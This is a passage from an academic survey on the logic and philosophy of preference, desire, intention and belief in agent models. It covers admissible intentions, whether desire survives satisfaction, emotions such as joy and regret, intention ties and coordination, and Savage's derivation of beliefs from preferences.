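AdmInt(φ) ≡ G(φ) ∧ E(φ) ∧ ¬B(φ)

G(φ) means that φ holds in all the most desirable worlds. E(φ) means that φ holds in at least one world of the model, so the agent does not know it to be false. The last clause requires that the agent does not already believe φ. A companion paper by Souza, Vieira and colleagues (2019), *A Dynamic Preference Logic for reasoning about Agent Programming*, describes an intention as a desire that the agent believes to be possible and has not yet achieved.

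The last two clauses exclude the two cases in which a preference can exist without an intention. Clara on the slope fails the third clause because she believes she is skiing, and the terminally ill patient fails the second because she knows she will not be healthy, but both can keep their preferences.

In Souza and colleagues' logic, however, the second clause has no effect. There is always at least one most desirable world, so if φ holds in all the most desirable worlds, it holds in at least one world. G(φ) therefore already implies E(φ). The implication holds because the model contains only worlds compatible with what the agent knows. The patient is ill in all of them, including the most desirable, so she counts as desiring her illness. Souza and colleagues build this into their agent programs by requiring a coherent program to list everything the agent knows among the agent's strongest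 desires. Cohen and Levesque's realism condition has a similar effect on choice.

The formula works as its description suggests if we replace G(φ) with a preference that also ranks the worlds the agent has ruled out:

(φ ≻ ¬φ) ∧ E(φ) ∧ ¬B(φ)

The model also contains worlds the agent has ruled out, so E now has to mean "holds in some world the agent has not ruled out". The patient then meets the first condition but fails the second.

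The formula also has no tenses, which causes a problem. On Thursday evening Clara knows that she is at home, so she has ruled out every world where she is skiing, and E(s) is false. This means that under the formula she could not plan the trip. Similarly, someone who knows that a door is shut could not intend it to be open. Changing the content to "Clara skis on Saturday" helps at first, because she does not know that this is false. But once she has bought her tickets she may well believe it, and the third clause then makes her intention inadmissible even though the plan is going well. It is better to leave s undated and treat her present whereabouts as something she believes rather than knows. Worlds where she is skiing then remain in the model as implausible ones, and "knowledge" covers only what no plan of hers could change.

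On this reading Clara may admissibly intend to ski even during the meeting, but she does not yet intend to. In Souza and colleagues' definition, an agent intends φ only if she has also adopted a plan that she believes she can carry out and believes would make φ true. Clara has such a plan by the evening but loses it on Saturday, because after each change of belief an agent keeps only the plans whose results she may still admissibly intend.

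This definition requires a plan that the agent believes will succeed, which is stricter than Bratman's view. The sprinter who thinks she probably won't break the record has no such plan, so by this definition she does not intend to break it. Souza and colleagues assume for simplicity that every plan has a fixed result, which excludes plans that only might work.

The companion paper also makes the formula conditional, so that an agent can intend different things in different contexts. Suppose Clara's preference depends on the weather, so that she skis in the best worlds with snow and hikes in the best worlds without it. If she does not yet know whether it will snow, she may admissibly intend to ski given snow and to hike given no snow.

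### Attitudes limited to what seems possible

*A Computationally Grounded Framework for Cognitive Attitudes (extended version)* (de Lima, Lorini and colleagues, 2024) defines attraction and repulsion in two forms, one covering all states and the other only those the agent considers possible. A state is *attractive* to an agent if it satisfies at least one thing she wants, and *repulsive* if it contains at least one thing she wants to avoid. She is *completely* attracted to φ if every state where φ holds is attractive, and *realistically* attracted to φ if every such state that she considers possible is attractive. Complete and realistic repulsion are defined the same way, using repulsive states.

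Suppose Clara wants to ski and to avoid meetings. She is completely attracted to skiing whether she is in a meeting or on the slope, because the definition does not mention her beliefs about where she is. Complete attraction therefore has both properties in Asher and Lascarides's footnote.

Realistic attraction does not work for Clara in the meeting. She considers no skiing state possible, so it is trivially true that every skiing state she considers possible is both attractive and repulsive. De Lima and colleagues accept this result, explaining that an agent who believes φ has no realistic concern about ¬φ and so is willing to appreciate and despise it at the same time.

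The result is harder to accept for preferences. De Lima and colleagues say that an agent is *motivated* by what attracts but does not repel her, and *demotivated* by what repels but does not attract her. She prefers φ to ψ if φ motivates her and ψ does not, or if ψ demotivates her and φ does not. If nothing about the meeting attracts Clara, every state she considers possible is repulsive and none is attractive, so not skiing realistically demotivates her. Skiing does not demotivate her, because it trivially attracts her as well as repelling her, so she realistically prefers skiing to not skiing. This seems right, but by the same argument she realistically prefers being in prison to not being in prison, and anything else she believes false to its negation. On the slope, the error is reversed. If every state she considers possible is attractive and at least one is not repulsive, she realistically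 prefers everything she believes to its negation, including what she believes about the price of the lift pass.

The realistic attitudes are more useful for choices that are still open. De Lima and colleagues describe a boy, Bob, who dislikes being tired and believes that tidying his room will tire him. He is realistically repelled by tidying, because it tires him in every state he considers possible, so he prefers to leave the room as it is. He is not completely repelled by it, because there are states he considers impossible where he tidies without getting tired. His mother can threaten to stop him watching television if he does not tidy, promise him crepes if he does, or convince him that the work won't necessarily tire him. Any two of these reverse his preference. For example, if she uses the threat and the promise, tidying both attracts and repels him, while not tidying only repels him.

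Bob's preference is extrinsic, so it should depend on what he believes tidying would lead to. Clara's is intrinsic, and restricting it to the states she believes possible only loses information. A model of both people needs both kinds of attitude. Complete attraction also has the odd consequence that anyone completely attracted to skiing is completely attracted to skiing and breaking a leg. In this logic, someone who is completely attracted to skiing but wants to avoid broken legs is ambivalent about the combination.

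### How preferences end

According to the footnote, preferences *can* persist after they are satisfied, though many do not. Before the trip, Clara prefers that the ski shop stay open late because she needs boots. Once she has bought them, she no longer cares when the shop closes. Her preference was extrinsic: she held it only as a means to getting boots, so it lapsed once she had them. It would also have lapsed if a friend had lent her some.

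Intrinsic preferences can fade as well. After six hours on the slope Clara is tired and would rather sit in the hut with a bowl of soup. If the model contains only the undated sentence s, she preferred s to ¬s in the morning and prefers ¬s to s in the afternoon, and the modeller has to record a change of preference. But she may have wanted all along to ski at eleven and to stop by four. With dated contents, both preferences can hold throughout the day:

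- (skiing at 11) ≻ (not skiing at 11)
- (not skiing at 4) ≻ (skiing at 4)

On Sunday, a person can still prefer to have skied at eleven on Saturday, though nothing she does now could affect whether she did. That preference has a clock time in its content, but the modeller cannot always specify one for an appetite, because a hungry person wants to eat until she is full and may not know in advance when that will be. A condition such as "while hungry" works better. It also distinguishes an appetite that eating has satisfied for the moment from a change of taste, as when a smoker comes to dislike cigarettes.

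Unlike an intention, a preference does not have to end when the agent believes it has been satisfied. Whether it ends depends on its content, what it is based on and who has it.

### Can we want what we already have?

Some philosophers deny that desires survive satisfaction. In Plato's *Symposium*, Socrates argues that people desire only what they lack. If a strong man claims to want to be strong, Socrates takes him to mean that he wants future strength, which he does not yet have. A related claim, sometimes called the death of desire principle, is that a desire ends once the agent believes it is satisfied.

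The view makes good sense if desires serve to move people to act. Clara's desire to ski explains why she books a train and packs her boots. Once she is skiing, she has nothing left to do to bring that about. What she feels then seems to be enjoyment or contentment, and we may see no reason to add that she also wants to be skiing.

Ordinary talk also gives the view some support. *A theory of bouletic reasoning*, by researchers at the US Naval Research Laboratory, concerns the conclusions people draw from verbs of desire. For example, if we hear that Lee wants to be in love, we tend to conclude that Lee is not. The theory treats this implication as part of what such verbs mean: "you cannot want what is already true".

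Linguists arrived at a similar restriction for technical reasons. In *(Counter)factual Want Ascriptions and Conditional Belief*, Grano and Phillips-Brown (2022) trace it to work by Irene Heim in 1992 and later by Kai von Fintel. On this approach, "Clara wants to ski" is true if, among the worlds compatible with her beliefs, she prefers those where she skis to those where she does not. If she is certain either way, one of the two groups is empty. In von Fintel's version, she wants whatever is true in the best worlds compatible with her beliefs, so she would want everything she believes, much as the agents of Souza and colleagues desire everything they know. To avoid this, defenders of the approach propose that "S wants p" has no truth value if S believes p or believes that p is false.

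This proposal is too strong. Grano and Phillips-Brown's examples include a speaker who wants it to rain tomorrow and believes that it will, and Al, who wants a promotion but believes he won't get one. Sentences reporting these desires are normal and informative. Heim herself noticed a case of the second kind, a speaker who wants the weekend to last forever while knowing that it will end in a few hours.

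Heim had an answer to some cases of the first kind. In one, John hires a babysitter because he wants to go to the cinema tonight, and he already believes that he will go. Heim set aside beliefs that rest on the agent's own intentions and kept only what the agent believes will be the case however he chooses to act. That leaves worlds where John stays at home, which can be compared with worlds where he goes. But this does not help with the rain example, since the speaker believes that it will rain whatever she does.

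The rain example refutes the claim that we cannot want what we believe will happen, but it does not refute Socrates, because tomorrow's rain has not fallen yet. To refute him we need a desire about the present, such as Sabine Iatridou's example of someone who lives in Bolivia because she wants to live in Bolivia. Socrates could reply that she wants to *go on* living there, and that this is why she has not left. The reply explains why she stays, but it changes what she said. She may want to live in Bolivia this year and plan to move to Peru in January. She would then be living where she wants to live without wanting to go on living there for long.

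We can also ask Clara on the chairlift whether she wants to be skiing. If people could want only what they don't have, the right answer would be no. But that answer would suggest that she would rather be somewhere else.

There is another explanation for the inference that Lee is not in love. English has "be glad" for things the speaker takes to be true and "wish" for things she takes to be false. Grano and Phillips-Brown speculate that competition from these expressions makes "want" sound slightly worse in such cases. If so, a hearer concludes that Lee is not in love, because a speaker who thought he was would probably have used another expression. The conclusion would be an implicature, which the sentence suggests but does not strictly entail. A speaker can cancel an implicature without contradiction, and "Lee wants to be in love, and luckily he is" does not sound contradictory.

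Part of the dispute is about the word "desire". Someone who wants to reserve it for what we lack can define a lacking desire as (φ ≻ ¬φ) ∧ ¬Bφ, and Clara's desire will then end on the slope while her preference continues. But we cannot define preference from lacking desires alone. A model that contains only lacking desires does not represent what Clara prefers once she is on the slope, so it cannot predict that she will turn down a lift back to the office. This is a good reason for a modeller to start with the persistent attitude, whichever of the two should be called "desire".

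### Which unreal worlds matter

If a ranking covers worlds Clara has ruled out, it covers a great many of them. In some she is skiing in sunshine, and in others an avalanche is about to bury her. When she says in the meeting that she wants to be skiing, she is not comparing the meeting with all of these worlds.

Grano and Phillips-Brown discuss a proposal, based on work by Aynat Rubinstein, that the context of the conversation supplies the extra worlds from what is possible given the actual circumstances. They object with a story about Al. Unknown to him, envious assassins will poison him and his family if he is promoted. Given the actual circumstances, the worlds where he gets the promotion are terrible, so the proposal predicts that he does not want it. But he does want it, because he knows nothing about the assassins. (A friend who knew about them might tell him "You don't want to be promoted",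 but she would be giving advice based on her own information.)

Their own account uses the agent's *conditional beliefs*, meaning what she believes will happen if p is true, or would happen if it were. She wants p if she prefers what she believes would happen if p were true to what she believes would happen if it were not. The account represents these two outcomes as sets of worlds. For each world compatible with her beliefs, the first set contains the closest world to it where p holds, and the second contains the closest world to it where p fails.

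Suppose Clara has no idea what the weather is like in the mountains, so that two worlds are compatible with her beliefs:

- m1, where she is in the meeting and the slopes are sunny
- m2, where she is in the meeting and snow is falling on the slopes

The closest skiing world to m1 is one where she skis in the sun, and the closest to m2 is one where she skis in falling snow. She is not skiing in m1 or m2, so each is its own closest world without skiing. She prefers both kinds of skiing to both meetings, so she wants to be skiing. The avalanche doesn't affect this, because she does not believe there would be one. If a colleague shows her a report that avalanches have struck the resort, the selected worlds change and she may no longer want to be there, although she likes skiing as much as before.

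If an agent considers both p and ¬p possible, the account gives the same result as the older one. Grano and Phillips-Brown require the selection to stay within the worlds compatible with her beliefs whenever these include a world where p holds. The selection goes beyond her beliefs only when necessary, as for Clara in the meeting.

"Closest" cannot just mean "most similar". Grano and Phillips-Brown repeat a case from John Pollock in which someone leaves a coat in a bar overnight. One potential thief passes it at ten o'clock and another at midnight, and neither takes it. A world where the coat disappears at midnight matches the actual world for two hours longer than one where it disappears at ten. If closeness were similarity, then if anyone had stolen the coat, it would have disappeared at midnight, and we have no reason to believe that. Grano and Phillips-Brown leave open how to select the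 closest worlds. A modeller who uses their account therefore has to supply the agent's conditional beliefs separately, because neither the agent's ordinary beliefs nor her preferences determine them.

Von Fintel and Iatridou (2023), in *Prolegomena to a theory of X-marking*, observe that in many languages the forms that mark a conditional as counterfactual also appear in expressions of wishes. English uses the past tense in both "If I were skiing, I would be happy" and "I wish I were skiing". Greek speakers express "wish" by adding the past tense used in counterfactuals to the verb "want".

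Counterfactual marking on a desire verb leaves the desire intact, so the Greek speaker is saying what she actually wants. Wimmer, in *Counterfactual wishing as multiple agreement*, treats this as a puzzle, since the marking might be expected to turn the sentence into a claim about what she would want in other circumstances. He argues that in German the marking on the verb has no meaning of its own and only agrees with a counterfactual element elsewhere in the sentence. A German Clara who says "Ich wünschte, ich wäre auf der Piste" ("I wish I were on the slope") wants to be on the slope and believes she isn't, which in the notation used here is (s ≻ ¬s) ∧ B¬s.

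### Joy, regret and welfare

Because preferences and beliefs can combine freely, a model can use them to define some emotions. In a logic of emotions published in 2009, Carole Adam, Andreas Herzig and Dominique Longin define joy as believing something that one also desires:

Joy(φ) = Bφ ∧ (φ ≻ ¬φ)

On the slope, Clara feels joy that she is skiing. Reversing the preference gives distress, which she feels in the meeting, where she believes she is not skiing and would prefer to be. If desires ended when the agent believed them satisfied, joy would be impossible by definition. Defining joy with intention instead of desire would also make it impossible, since nobody intends what she believes she has already achieved.

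The definition sometimes predicts joy where there is none. Clara prefers having two legs to having one and believes that she has two, but she does not feel joy about it all day. She might feel it after a bad fall, when she finds that she can still stand. This suggests that joy also depends on how recently she learned the good news, or on whether she had been in doubt. A desire that is too general causes a different problem. Clara normally prefers skiing, but if she skis in the rain all Saturday, she may be miserable even though she believes that she is skiing. The modeller can instead give her a preference for skiing in dry weather, and then the definition no longer predicts joy.

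Regret requires a belief about what the agent could have done. Suppose a colleague offered to take Clara's place in the meeting and she said no. She now believes that she is not skiing, prefers to be skiing, and believes that she would be skiing if she had accepted. Without the last belief, she would be disappointed but would have nothing to regret. The world in which she accepted is one she has ruled out, so a model that deletes such worlds cannot represent her regret.

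Persistence also matters to philosophers who hold that a person's life goes well to the extent that she gets what she wants. As a child, Clara wanted above all to spend her fiftieth birthday skiing. By fifty she hates the cold. If friends take her skiing anyway, they satisfy the childhood desire, but this hardly seems to do her any good. Some desire theorists, including Chris Heathwood in 2005, therefore hold that satisfying a desire benefits someone only if she still has it when it is satisfied, a condition called *concurrence*.

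Concurrence makes sense only if desires can outlast satisfaction. If a desire ended as soon as its object came about, no satisfied desire would meet the requirement. If it ended when the agent *believed* it satisfied, she could benefit only from satisfactions she had not yet noticed. Clara, for example, would stop benefiting from her day on the slope once she noticed that she was skiing.

The concurrence requirement also has a drawback. The woman who makes a will wants her niece to have the house, but by the time the niece receives it, the woman is dead and no longer wants anything. A theory with this requirement therefore implies that carrying out her wish does her no good.

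## Choosing which attitude to treat as primitive

Every model leaves some terms undefined, which logicians call *primitive*, and uses them to define or explain others. One reason to treat preferences as primitive is that Clara's preference for skiing lasts from the meeting to the slope, while her intention comes and goes. But calling preferences primitive can mean three different things.

People who call preference primitive may mean that no formula in their model defines it. They may instead be making a claim about the mind, that an agent's preferences neither consist of more basic attitudes nor result from them. Or they may be making a claim about evidence, that we observe an agent's preferences and have to infer everything else about the agent from them.

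Whether a model leaves an attitude undefined, whether that attitude is basic in the mind, and whether we can observe it are separate questions. In *A Qualitative Theory of Cognitive Attitudes and their Change*, Lorini (2021) takes two orderings of worlds as primitive, by plausibility and by desirability, and defines belief, desire and preference from them. Preference could still be basic in the mind. Asher and Lascarides define preference using the label OK for good outcomes, and they also say that other people's preferences are hidden, so we have to estimate them from actions and words. Leonard Savage left preference undefined in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), and many economists add that choices reveal it. Someone could agree with them and still think that an agent prefers one bet to another because of what she believes, which would make her belief more basic.

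A modeller has four main options:

| The model starts from | What happens to intention | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Belief, desire and intention | It has its own operator, and axioms limit how it combines with the rest | Rao and Georgeff |
| Belief, with desire or choice | The model defines it | Cohen and Levesque |
| Preference and belief | Default rules predict it | Asher and Lascarides |
| Preference over acts | The model leaves it out, and derives belief and utility | Savage |

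### An operator for each attitude

Separate operators let the modeller decide how stubborn an agent is. They also let her describe someone who prefers to stop smoking and believes he can but has not formed the intention, because the intention does not follow by definition from the preference and the belief.

The disadvantage is that the model does not explain where intentions come from. Governatori, Olivieri and colleagues (2015), in *The Rationale behind the Concept of Goal*, criticise such models for fixing an agent's desires and intentions in advance and only then checking whether they are consistent. In their example, Alice's first choice for Saturday is to visit John, her second is to visit her parents, and her third is to watch a film at home. Then she learns that John is away. Under Rao and Georgeff's strong realism she can no longer intend to visit John, but it does not follow that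 she now intends to visit her parents. The modeller has to add that intention by hand, although it could be predicted from her ranking.

Governatori and colleagues therefore derive all of Alice's motives from ranked lists of outcomes. Her goal is the outcome she likes most, and her intention is the best outcome that her beliefs do not rule out. Her goal is still to visit John, but she intends to visit her parents because her beliefs rule out visiting him. Governatori and colleagues also define a *social* intention, which must break no rules. If John is at home under house arrest and the law forbids visitors, a law-abiding Alice again intends to visit her parents.

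### Intention as desire and belief

Some philosophers have tried to define intention using only desire and belief, which is less than Cohen and Levesque use. In 1963, Donald Davidson denied that "the intention with which" someone acts is a separate state of mind. If a man opens a window because he wants to let out the smoke, we describe his action by this desire and his belief that opening the window will satisfy it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) gives the problem case of someone who intends to write a book review but has not yet opened the book. There is no action to describe, so the intention must be something else. Davidson came to accept this, and in 1978 he identified intention with an unconditional judgement that the action is desirable.

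Robert Audi proposed in 1973 that to intend an action is to believe that one will do it and to have a suitable desire that guides one towards it. Wayne Davis objected that the belief and the desire might be unrelated. For example, a guest who plans to be polite may want to insult her host, and also believe that she will because she always loses her temper at dinner. Davis therefore required the agent to believe that she will do the action *because* she wants to. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, the belief then only reflects the fact that the desire is already moving her to act.

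Sinhababu (2013), in *The Desire-Belief Account of Intention Explains Everything*, drops the requirement that the agent believe she will succeed. On his account, an agent intends φ if three conditions hold:

1. She desires φ.
2. She believes that a certain situation will arise, and that behaving in a certain way in it would make φ more likely.
3. If she believed that the situation had arisen, this desire and belief would make her begin the behaviour without further practical reasoning.

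The force of a motive is the strength of the desire multiplied by how much the action raises the probability of satisfying it. A basketball player throws from beyond the halfway line in the last second. If his desire to score has strength 100 and the throw raises his chance from 0 to 0.02, the force is 2, which is enough to make him throw if no stronger motive opposes it. He intends to score, although he believes he will probably miss.

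Bratman argued that desires and beliefs cannot explain why an intention excludes incompatible plans. Sinhababu answers that our beliefs about our own future actions exclude those plans. Suppose Mike believes at eight that at noon he will form an intention to go to the library, and will go. He has no such intention yet, but he already makes no other plans for noon. The account also explains why some intentions are less stable than others. A hungry man who intends to eat three pies in a contest may reconsider after the first because his desire has weakened, even though he has learnt nothing new.

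Sinhababu offers this as a claim about the human mind, not as a definition of "intention". He allows that artificial intelligences or aliens could have intentions made of something else. Even if he is right about people, a software designer can still give intention its own operator.

### Intention as a kind of belief

Other philosophers start from belief. In 1989, David Velleman described an intention as a self-fulfilling expectation. The agent has it because she wants it to come true, and it represents itself as having these features. Kieran Setiya describes an intention as a belief about what one is doing or going to do that can guide and motivate the action. Neither holds that every belief about one's future is an intention.

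Paul Grice noticed that it sounds odd to say "I intend to do it, but I might not", and these accounts explain why. They also explain two of Bratman's requirements. If intentions involve beliefs, someone who intends two things she knows to be incompatible has contradictory beliefs. And if Ann believes that she will go to Paris and that she can go only if her passport is renewed, she should believe that it will be renewed. But the second explanation is incomplete, because Ann could believe this because her mother always renews it for her, without intending to do anything about it herself.

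The clearest counterexamples are people who doubt themselves. Someone who knows she is forgetful may intend to post her bills on the way to work without believing that she will. Expecting without intending is also a problem for Velleman, who explains intentional action by a general tendency to do what we expect ourselves to do. Bratman objects that someone who expects to trip over a step would then be motivated to trip.

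Setiya's more cautious principle is that someone who does something intentionally either believes that she is doing it or is at least more confident of it than she would otherwise be. If neither is true, she must be doing it by means of something else that meets this condition. Sinhababu replies with a story about Bridget, a girl who often bounces in her chair without meaning to. A wizard convinces her that if she intends to bounce, she will freeze and only seem to be bouncing. Then he summons a demon that eats anyone who is not bouncing. Bridget bounces intentionally to save herself, and concludes that she is almost certainly sitting still. Without the intention, she would have been more confident that she was bouncing.

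Setiya anticipated cases like this, and would compare Bridget with a version of her who doesn't intend to bounce and whose automatic movements have also stopped. Sinhababu answers that without the intention, her fidgeting would have continued. His answer seems right, but the story is so contrived that it refutes only the claim that intention *necessarily* raises confidence. A model of ordinary people could keep Setiya's principle as a default.

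### Two equally good hotels

Suppose Ann finds two hotels in Paris, the Albion and the Bristol, that suit her equally well and cost the same. She decides on the Albion. Any definition of intention that mentions only her ranking of the hotels and her beliefs about them must treat the two alike, because she ranks them equally and believes the same things about both. It therefore implies that she intends to stay at both or at neither, when in fact she intends to stay only at the Albion. A modeller could add a rule for breaking ties, such as alphabetical order, but Ann did not use that rule to choose.

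Bratman used ties to argue against Davidson's 1978 view that intending is a kind of evaluative judgment. If intending to stay at the Albion means judging it better than any alternative, Ann cannot intend to stay at either of two equally good hotels. If it means judging the Albion no worse than any alternative, she can intend to stay at both, though she knows she can only sleep in one. Eugene Chislenko defends Davidson by suggesting that an agent can go without any intention until one option stands out. That might work for the hotels, since a slightly cheaper room would make one of them better, but not for options so different that a small improvement leaves the agent undecided. If Ann cannot decide between Paris and a walking holiday, taking five euros off the train fare will probably not help her choose.

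Audi's account has a similar problem. According to Mintoff's *How Can Intentions Make Actions Rational?*, it implies that someone who forms an intention to do something comes to desire doing it more than any other action. Ann would then prefer the Albion as soon as she decided on it. Her decision would explain her preference, but the account was supposed to use her desires to explain her decision.

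In Sinhababu's example of a near tie, Tanya is going to a bar for one drink, and on the way her intention switches several times between vodka and tequila because small changes in her desires tip the balance. In the same way, a passing thought could make the Albion slightly more attractive to Ann, so that she intends to stay only there, and the next thought could switch her intention to the Bristol. Her belief that she will stay at the Albion does not prevent this, because on Sinhababu's account she infers it from her intention, and both can change together. The account therefore predicts that intentions are least stable when the options are most evenly balanced. That seems true of Tanya but less true of Ann, who has stopped comparing hotels. The best time to test the prediction would be before she books, since a booking gives her a new reason to prefer the Albion.

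The belief accounts give the right result, because Ann can believe that she will stay at the Albion without thinking it better. But she seems to have no evidence for this belief before she forms it, since her desires favour neither hotel. Grice called a decision of this kind "licensed wishful thinking". Velleman and Gilbert Harman reply that she may form a belief without evidence if she knows that it will be true once she has it. Critics object that someone could then reasonably believe that she can jump across a chasm, provided that believing it would make her able to.

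### Meeting in the same place

Ties are harder to break when two people have to break them the same way. Suppose Ann and Ben have agreed to meet at a station with a north and a south entrance, but forgot to say which. Each wants only to be where the other is, so their preferences do not settle where either should go. A passing thought that makes Ann favour the north entrance does not help, because Ben does not know about it. If she sends him a message that she intends to go north, he has a reason to go there too.

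Coordination can also fail when both people have the same favourite outcome. Asher and Lascarides describe a game in which two speakers, R and C, each choose to insult or praise the other. Each cell lists R's payoff first, then C's.

| | C insults | C praises |
|---|---|---|
| R insults | 0, 0 | 3, −3 |
| R praises | −3, 3 | 4, 4 |

The game has two *Nash equilibria*, which are combinations of choices that neither player can improve on by changing only their own choice. Both players insult in one and praise in the other. Both rank mutual praise highest, but R should not praise if she expects an insult. If q is the probability that C praises, R's expected payoff is 4q − 3(1 − q) from praising and 3q from insulting, so praising is better only if q is above 0.75. R cannot work out whether q is that high just from knowing that C also maximises his payoff, because his best choice depends on what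 he expects her to do.

*Initiating Coordination* (Weirich 2007) argues that common knowledge of the payoffs and of each player's rationality is not enough for coordination. It proposes that players maximise utility twice, first among intentions and then among acts, and argues that this leads them to an equilibrium that is best for everyone. In the game above, that would be mutual praise. At the station the two equilibria are equally good, so looking for the best one does not help Ann and Ben. *Thinking before Acting* (Roy 2008) also adds intentions about the future to a theory of rational decisions.

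Coordination games and ties between options give a modeller good reason to represent an agent's decision and her preference ranking separately. They do not show that intention is a basic mental attitude, because a settled belief about what she will do next could serve the same function.

### Starting from preferences and beliefs

Asher and Lascarides keep an operator for intention but predict intentions from preferences and beliefs. In the conversation about getting to the restaurant Chop Chop, B objects to A's plan to drive. Assuming A first expects to find parking, the speakers' attitudes are as follows.

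| | A at first | B | A after B's objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference | To eat at Chop Chop | To eat at Chop Chop | To eat at Chop Chop |
| Belief | There is parking | There is no parking | There is no parking |
| Intention | To go by car | To get there some other way | To go by bus |

In many earlier models of conversation, a cooperative hearer normally adopts any intention the speaker reveals. By that standard, B should adopt the intention to drive, and B's objection looks uncooperative. Asher and Lascarides instead define cooperation by shared preferences. On their view, B cooperates by objecting, because driving would not get B and the speaker to the meal they both want.

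Asher and Lascarides's 2003 theory used an undefined relation called *choice* to record an agent's preferred way of achieving a goal. A modeller could state that agent A had chosen to travel by car, but the theory did not include the reasoning by which A would find the best way to travel. Asher and Lascarides later replaced the relation with the agent's preferences and its beliefs about which strategies are available.

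They call intentions a "byproduct of desires and beliefs", but they do not reduce intentions to them. The rules that connect the attitudes are defaults, so the model can contain an agent who prefers something, believes she can get it and still does not intend it, which a definition would rule out. Having a separate operator for intention also helps when outcomes are tied. In the 2012 version, an agent normally intends whatever holds in all the best outcomes that her beliefs allow. If Ann stays at the Albion in some of these outcomes and at the Bristol in the others, the rule predicts only that she intends to stay at one of the two. Once she has decided, the modeller can add her intention to stay at the Albion without adding a preference for it.

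A model that takes a ranking of outcomes as primitive still needs a way to rank actions. Lorini imagines two robots meeting at a crossroads. Each can stop, which costs time, or continue, which causes a collision if the other continues too. In his definitions, an optimistic agent compares the best outcome of each option and prefers to continue, because the other robot may stop and let it pass. A pessimistic agent compares the worst outcomes and prefers to stop, even though it ranks the outcomes in the same order. The modeller therefore has to decide how agents treat uncertainty before using the ranking to predict what they will do.

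### Deriving beliefs from preferences

Verbeek reports in *Reasons and Intentions* that social scientists mostly think of rationality as choosing the actions that best realise one's preferences, given one's beliefs. Savage showed how to work in the opposite direction, deriving an agent's beliefs and the utilities of outcomes from the agent's preferences among *acts*, where an act assigns an outcome to each possible state of the world.

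Suppose we offer Ann two bets with the same prize. She wins the first if it rains tomorrow. She wins the second if she draws one of 25 winning balls from an urn of 100. If she is indifferent between the bets, we can work out how likely she thinks rain is:

1. Ann does not care which particular balls win, so she treats every ball as equally likely. The probability of drawing a winning ball is therefore 0.25.
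2. Let u be the utility of the prize, let 0 be the utility of winning nothing, and let p be her probability for rain. The bet on rain is worth pu to her, and the bet on the urn is worth 0.25u.
3. She is indifferent, so pu = 0.25u.
4. She prefers the prize to nothing, so u is not 0 and we can divide by it. This gives p = 0.25.

We did not have to ask Ann what she believes or how much she values the prize. If she had preferred the urn, her probability of rain would have been below 0.25, and we could have removed winning balls until she was indifferent.

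The urn can also measure utility. Give a weekend at home utility 0 and a weekend in Paris utility 1. If Ann is indifferent between a guaranteed weekend in Rome and a bet that gives her Paris on 60 balls and home on the other 40, then Rome has utility 0.6.

Savage's proof does not need an urn, because he assumes that the agent can divide the possible states into events as improbable as necessary. He proved that if her preferences among acts satisfy his axioms, there is exactly one probability function P, and a utility function U that is unique apart from the choice of zero and unit, such that

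f ≻ g if and only if Σ P(s) · U(f(s)) > Σ P(s) · U(g(s))

Here f and g are acts, f(s) is the outcome of f in state s, and an integral replaces the sum if there are infinitely many states.

The derivation assumes that the prize is worth the same in every state. Suppose the prize is an umbrella, worth 3 to Ann if it rains and 1 if it does not, and she thinks the chance of rain is 0.25. The bet on rain is worth 0.25 × 3 = 0.75. An umbrella won from the urn is worth 0.25 × 3 + 0.75 × 1 = 1.5 on average, so she is indifferent between the two bets when half the balls win. We would wrongly conclude that she thinks the chance of rain is 0.5.

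Real preferences may also break Savage's axioms. Daniel Ellsberg pointed out in 1961 that many people prefer bets with known odds to bets with unknown odds. Someone might prefer a bet on drawing one of 50 balls out of 100 to a bet on rain, and also to a bet on no rain. Savage's method would then assign both rain and no rain a probability below 0.5, but the two must add up to 1, so no assignment of probabilities fits her preferences.

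For a modeller interested in plans, the theory's main drawback is that it does not represent intentions. It ranks acts but does not distinguish an agent who is still comparing them from one who has decided.

### Mental states or patterns of choice

Savage's proof leaves open what a preference is. Some economists, following Paul Samuelson's 1938 work on consumer choice, treat preferences as summaries of choices. On this view, "Ann prefers tea to coffee" means that she chooses tea when she could have either. Economists can then easily observe her preferences and do not have to speculate about her mind.

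Daniel Hausman argues against this view in *Preference, Value, Choice, and Welfare* (2012). He regards preferences as mental states in which an agent compares alternatives in all the respects she considers relevant. One of his reasons is that choices depend on beliefs as well as preferences. Romeo kills himself because he believes Juliet is dead. She is alive, so he has chosen death over a life with her, even though he does not prefer death.

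Johanna Thoma (*In Defence of Revealed Preference Theory*, 2021) concedes to such objections that economists must take an agent's beliefs into account when they describe her options, but argues that they can still define her preferences by what she chooses among those options. Romeo believes he is choosing between dying and living without Juliet, and his choice shows which of these he prefers.

Her reply deals with the Romeo example, but some preferences do not correspond to any choice. A terminally ill patient prefers to be healthy, but nobody can offer him health. We could say that he would choose a cure if there were one, but nobody observes that choice, so the behavioural view loses some of its advantage.

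Franz Dietrich and Christian List, in *Mentalism versus Behaviourism in Economics* (2016), object that behaviourists confuse the evidence for a theory with its subject. Even if choices were our only evidence, preferences could still be mental states that explain them, just as physicists infer unobserved particles from the tracks they leave. This argument is convincing, but it does not prove that preferences are mental states. That depends on whether theories that include such states explain behaviour better, as they probably do for conversation. B's refusal to drive to Chop Chop does not show whether B dislikes cars or expects no parking, and A needs to know which before making another suggestion.

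### Where preferences come from

If preferences are mental states, we can ask what they are based on. Fenrong Liu and Dick de Jongh derive them from an ordered list of *priorities*, properties that the agent wants her options to have. She prefers x to y if x has the most important property on which they differ.

Suppose Clara is looking for a flat. Most of all she wants one she can afford, then a quiet one, and then one near the station.

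| Flat | Affordable | Quiet | Near the station |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | No | Yes |
| 2 | Yes | No | No |
| 3 | Yes | Yes | No |

Flats 1 and 2 differ only in their distance from the station, so Clara prefers flat 1. She prefers flat 3 to both because it is quiet. If she then visits flat 3 and hears a motorway, she will prefer flat 1, although her priorities have not changed. The modeller does not have to assume that her preferences are asymmetric and transitive, because this follows from how her list of priorities generates them.

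Under this rule, no number of advantages lower down the list can make up for the noise in flat 1. In Dietrich and List's more flexible theory, an agent ranks whole combinations of the properties that matter to her in a given context. Clara could then accept some noise in return for a short walk to the station and a balcony. But the modeller has to supply the full ranking, which may be as much work as ranking the flats directly.

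These theories derive preference from priorities or a ranking of properties, which they treat as primitive. Sometimes we can explain a priority too. Clara may want quiet because she works at night and sleeps during the day. If she simply likes quiet, there may be no further explanation, and the modeller can reasonably treat that priority as primitive.

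## Computing an agent's intentions from its preferences and beliefs

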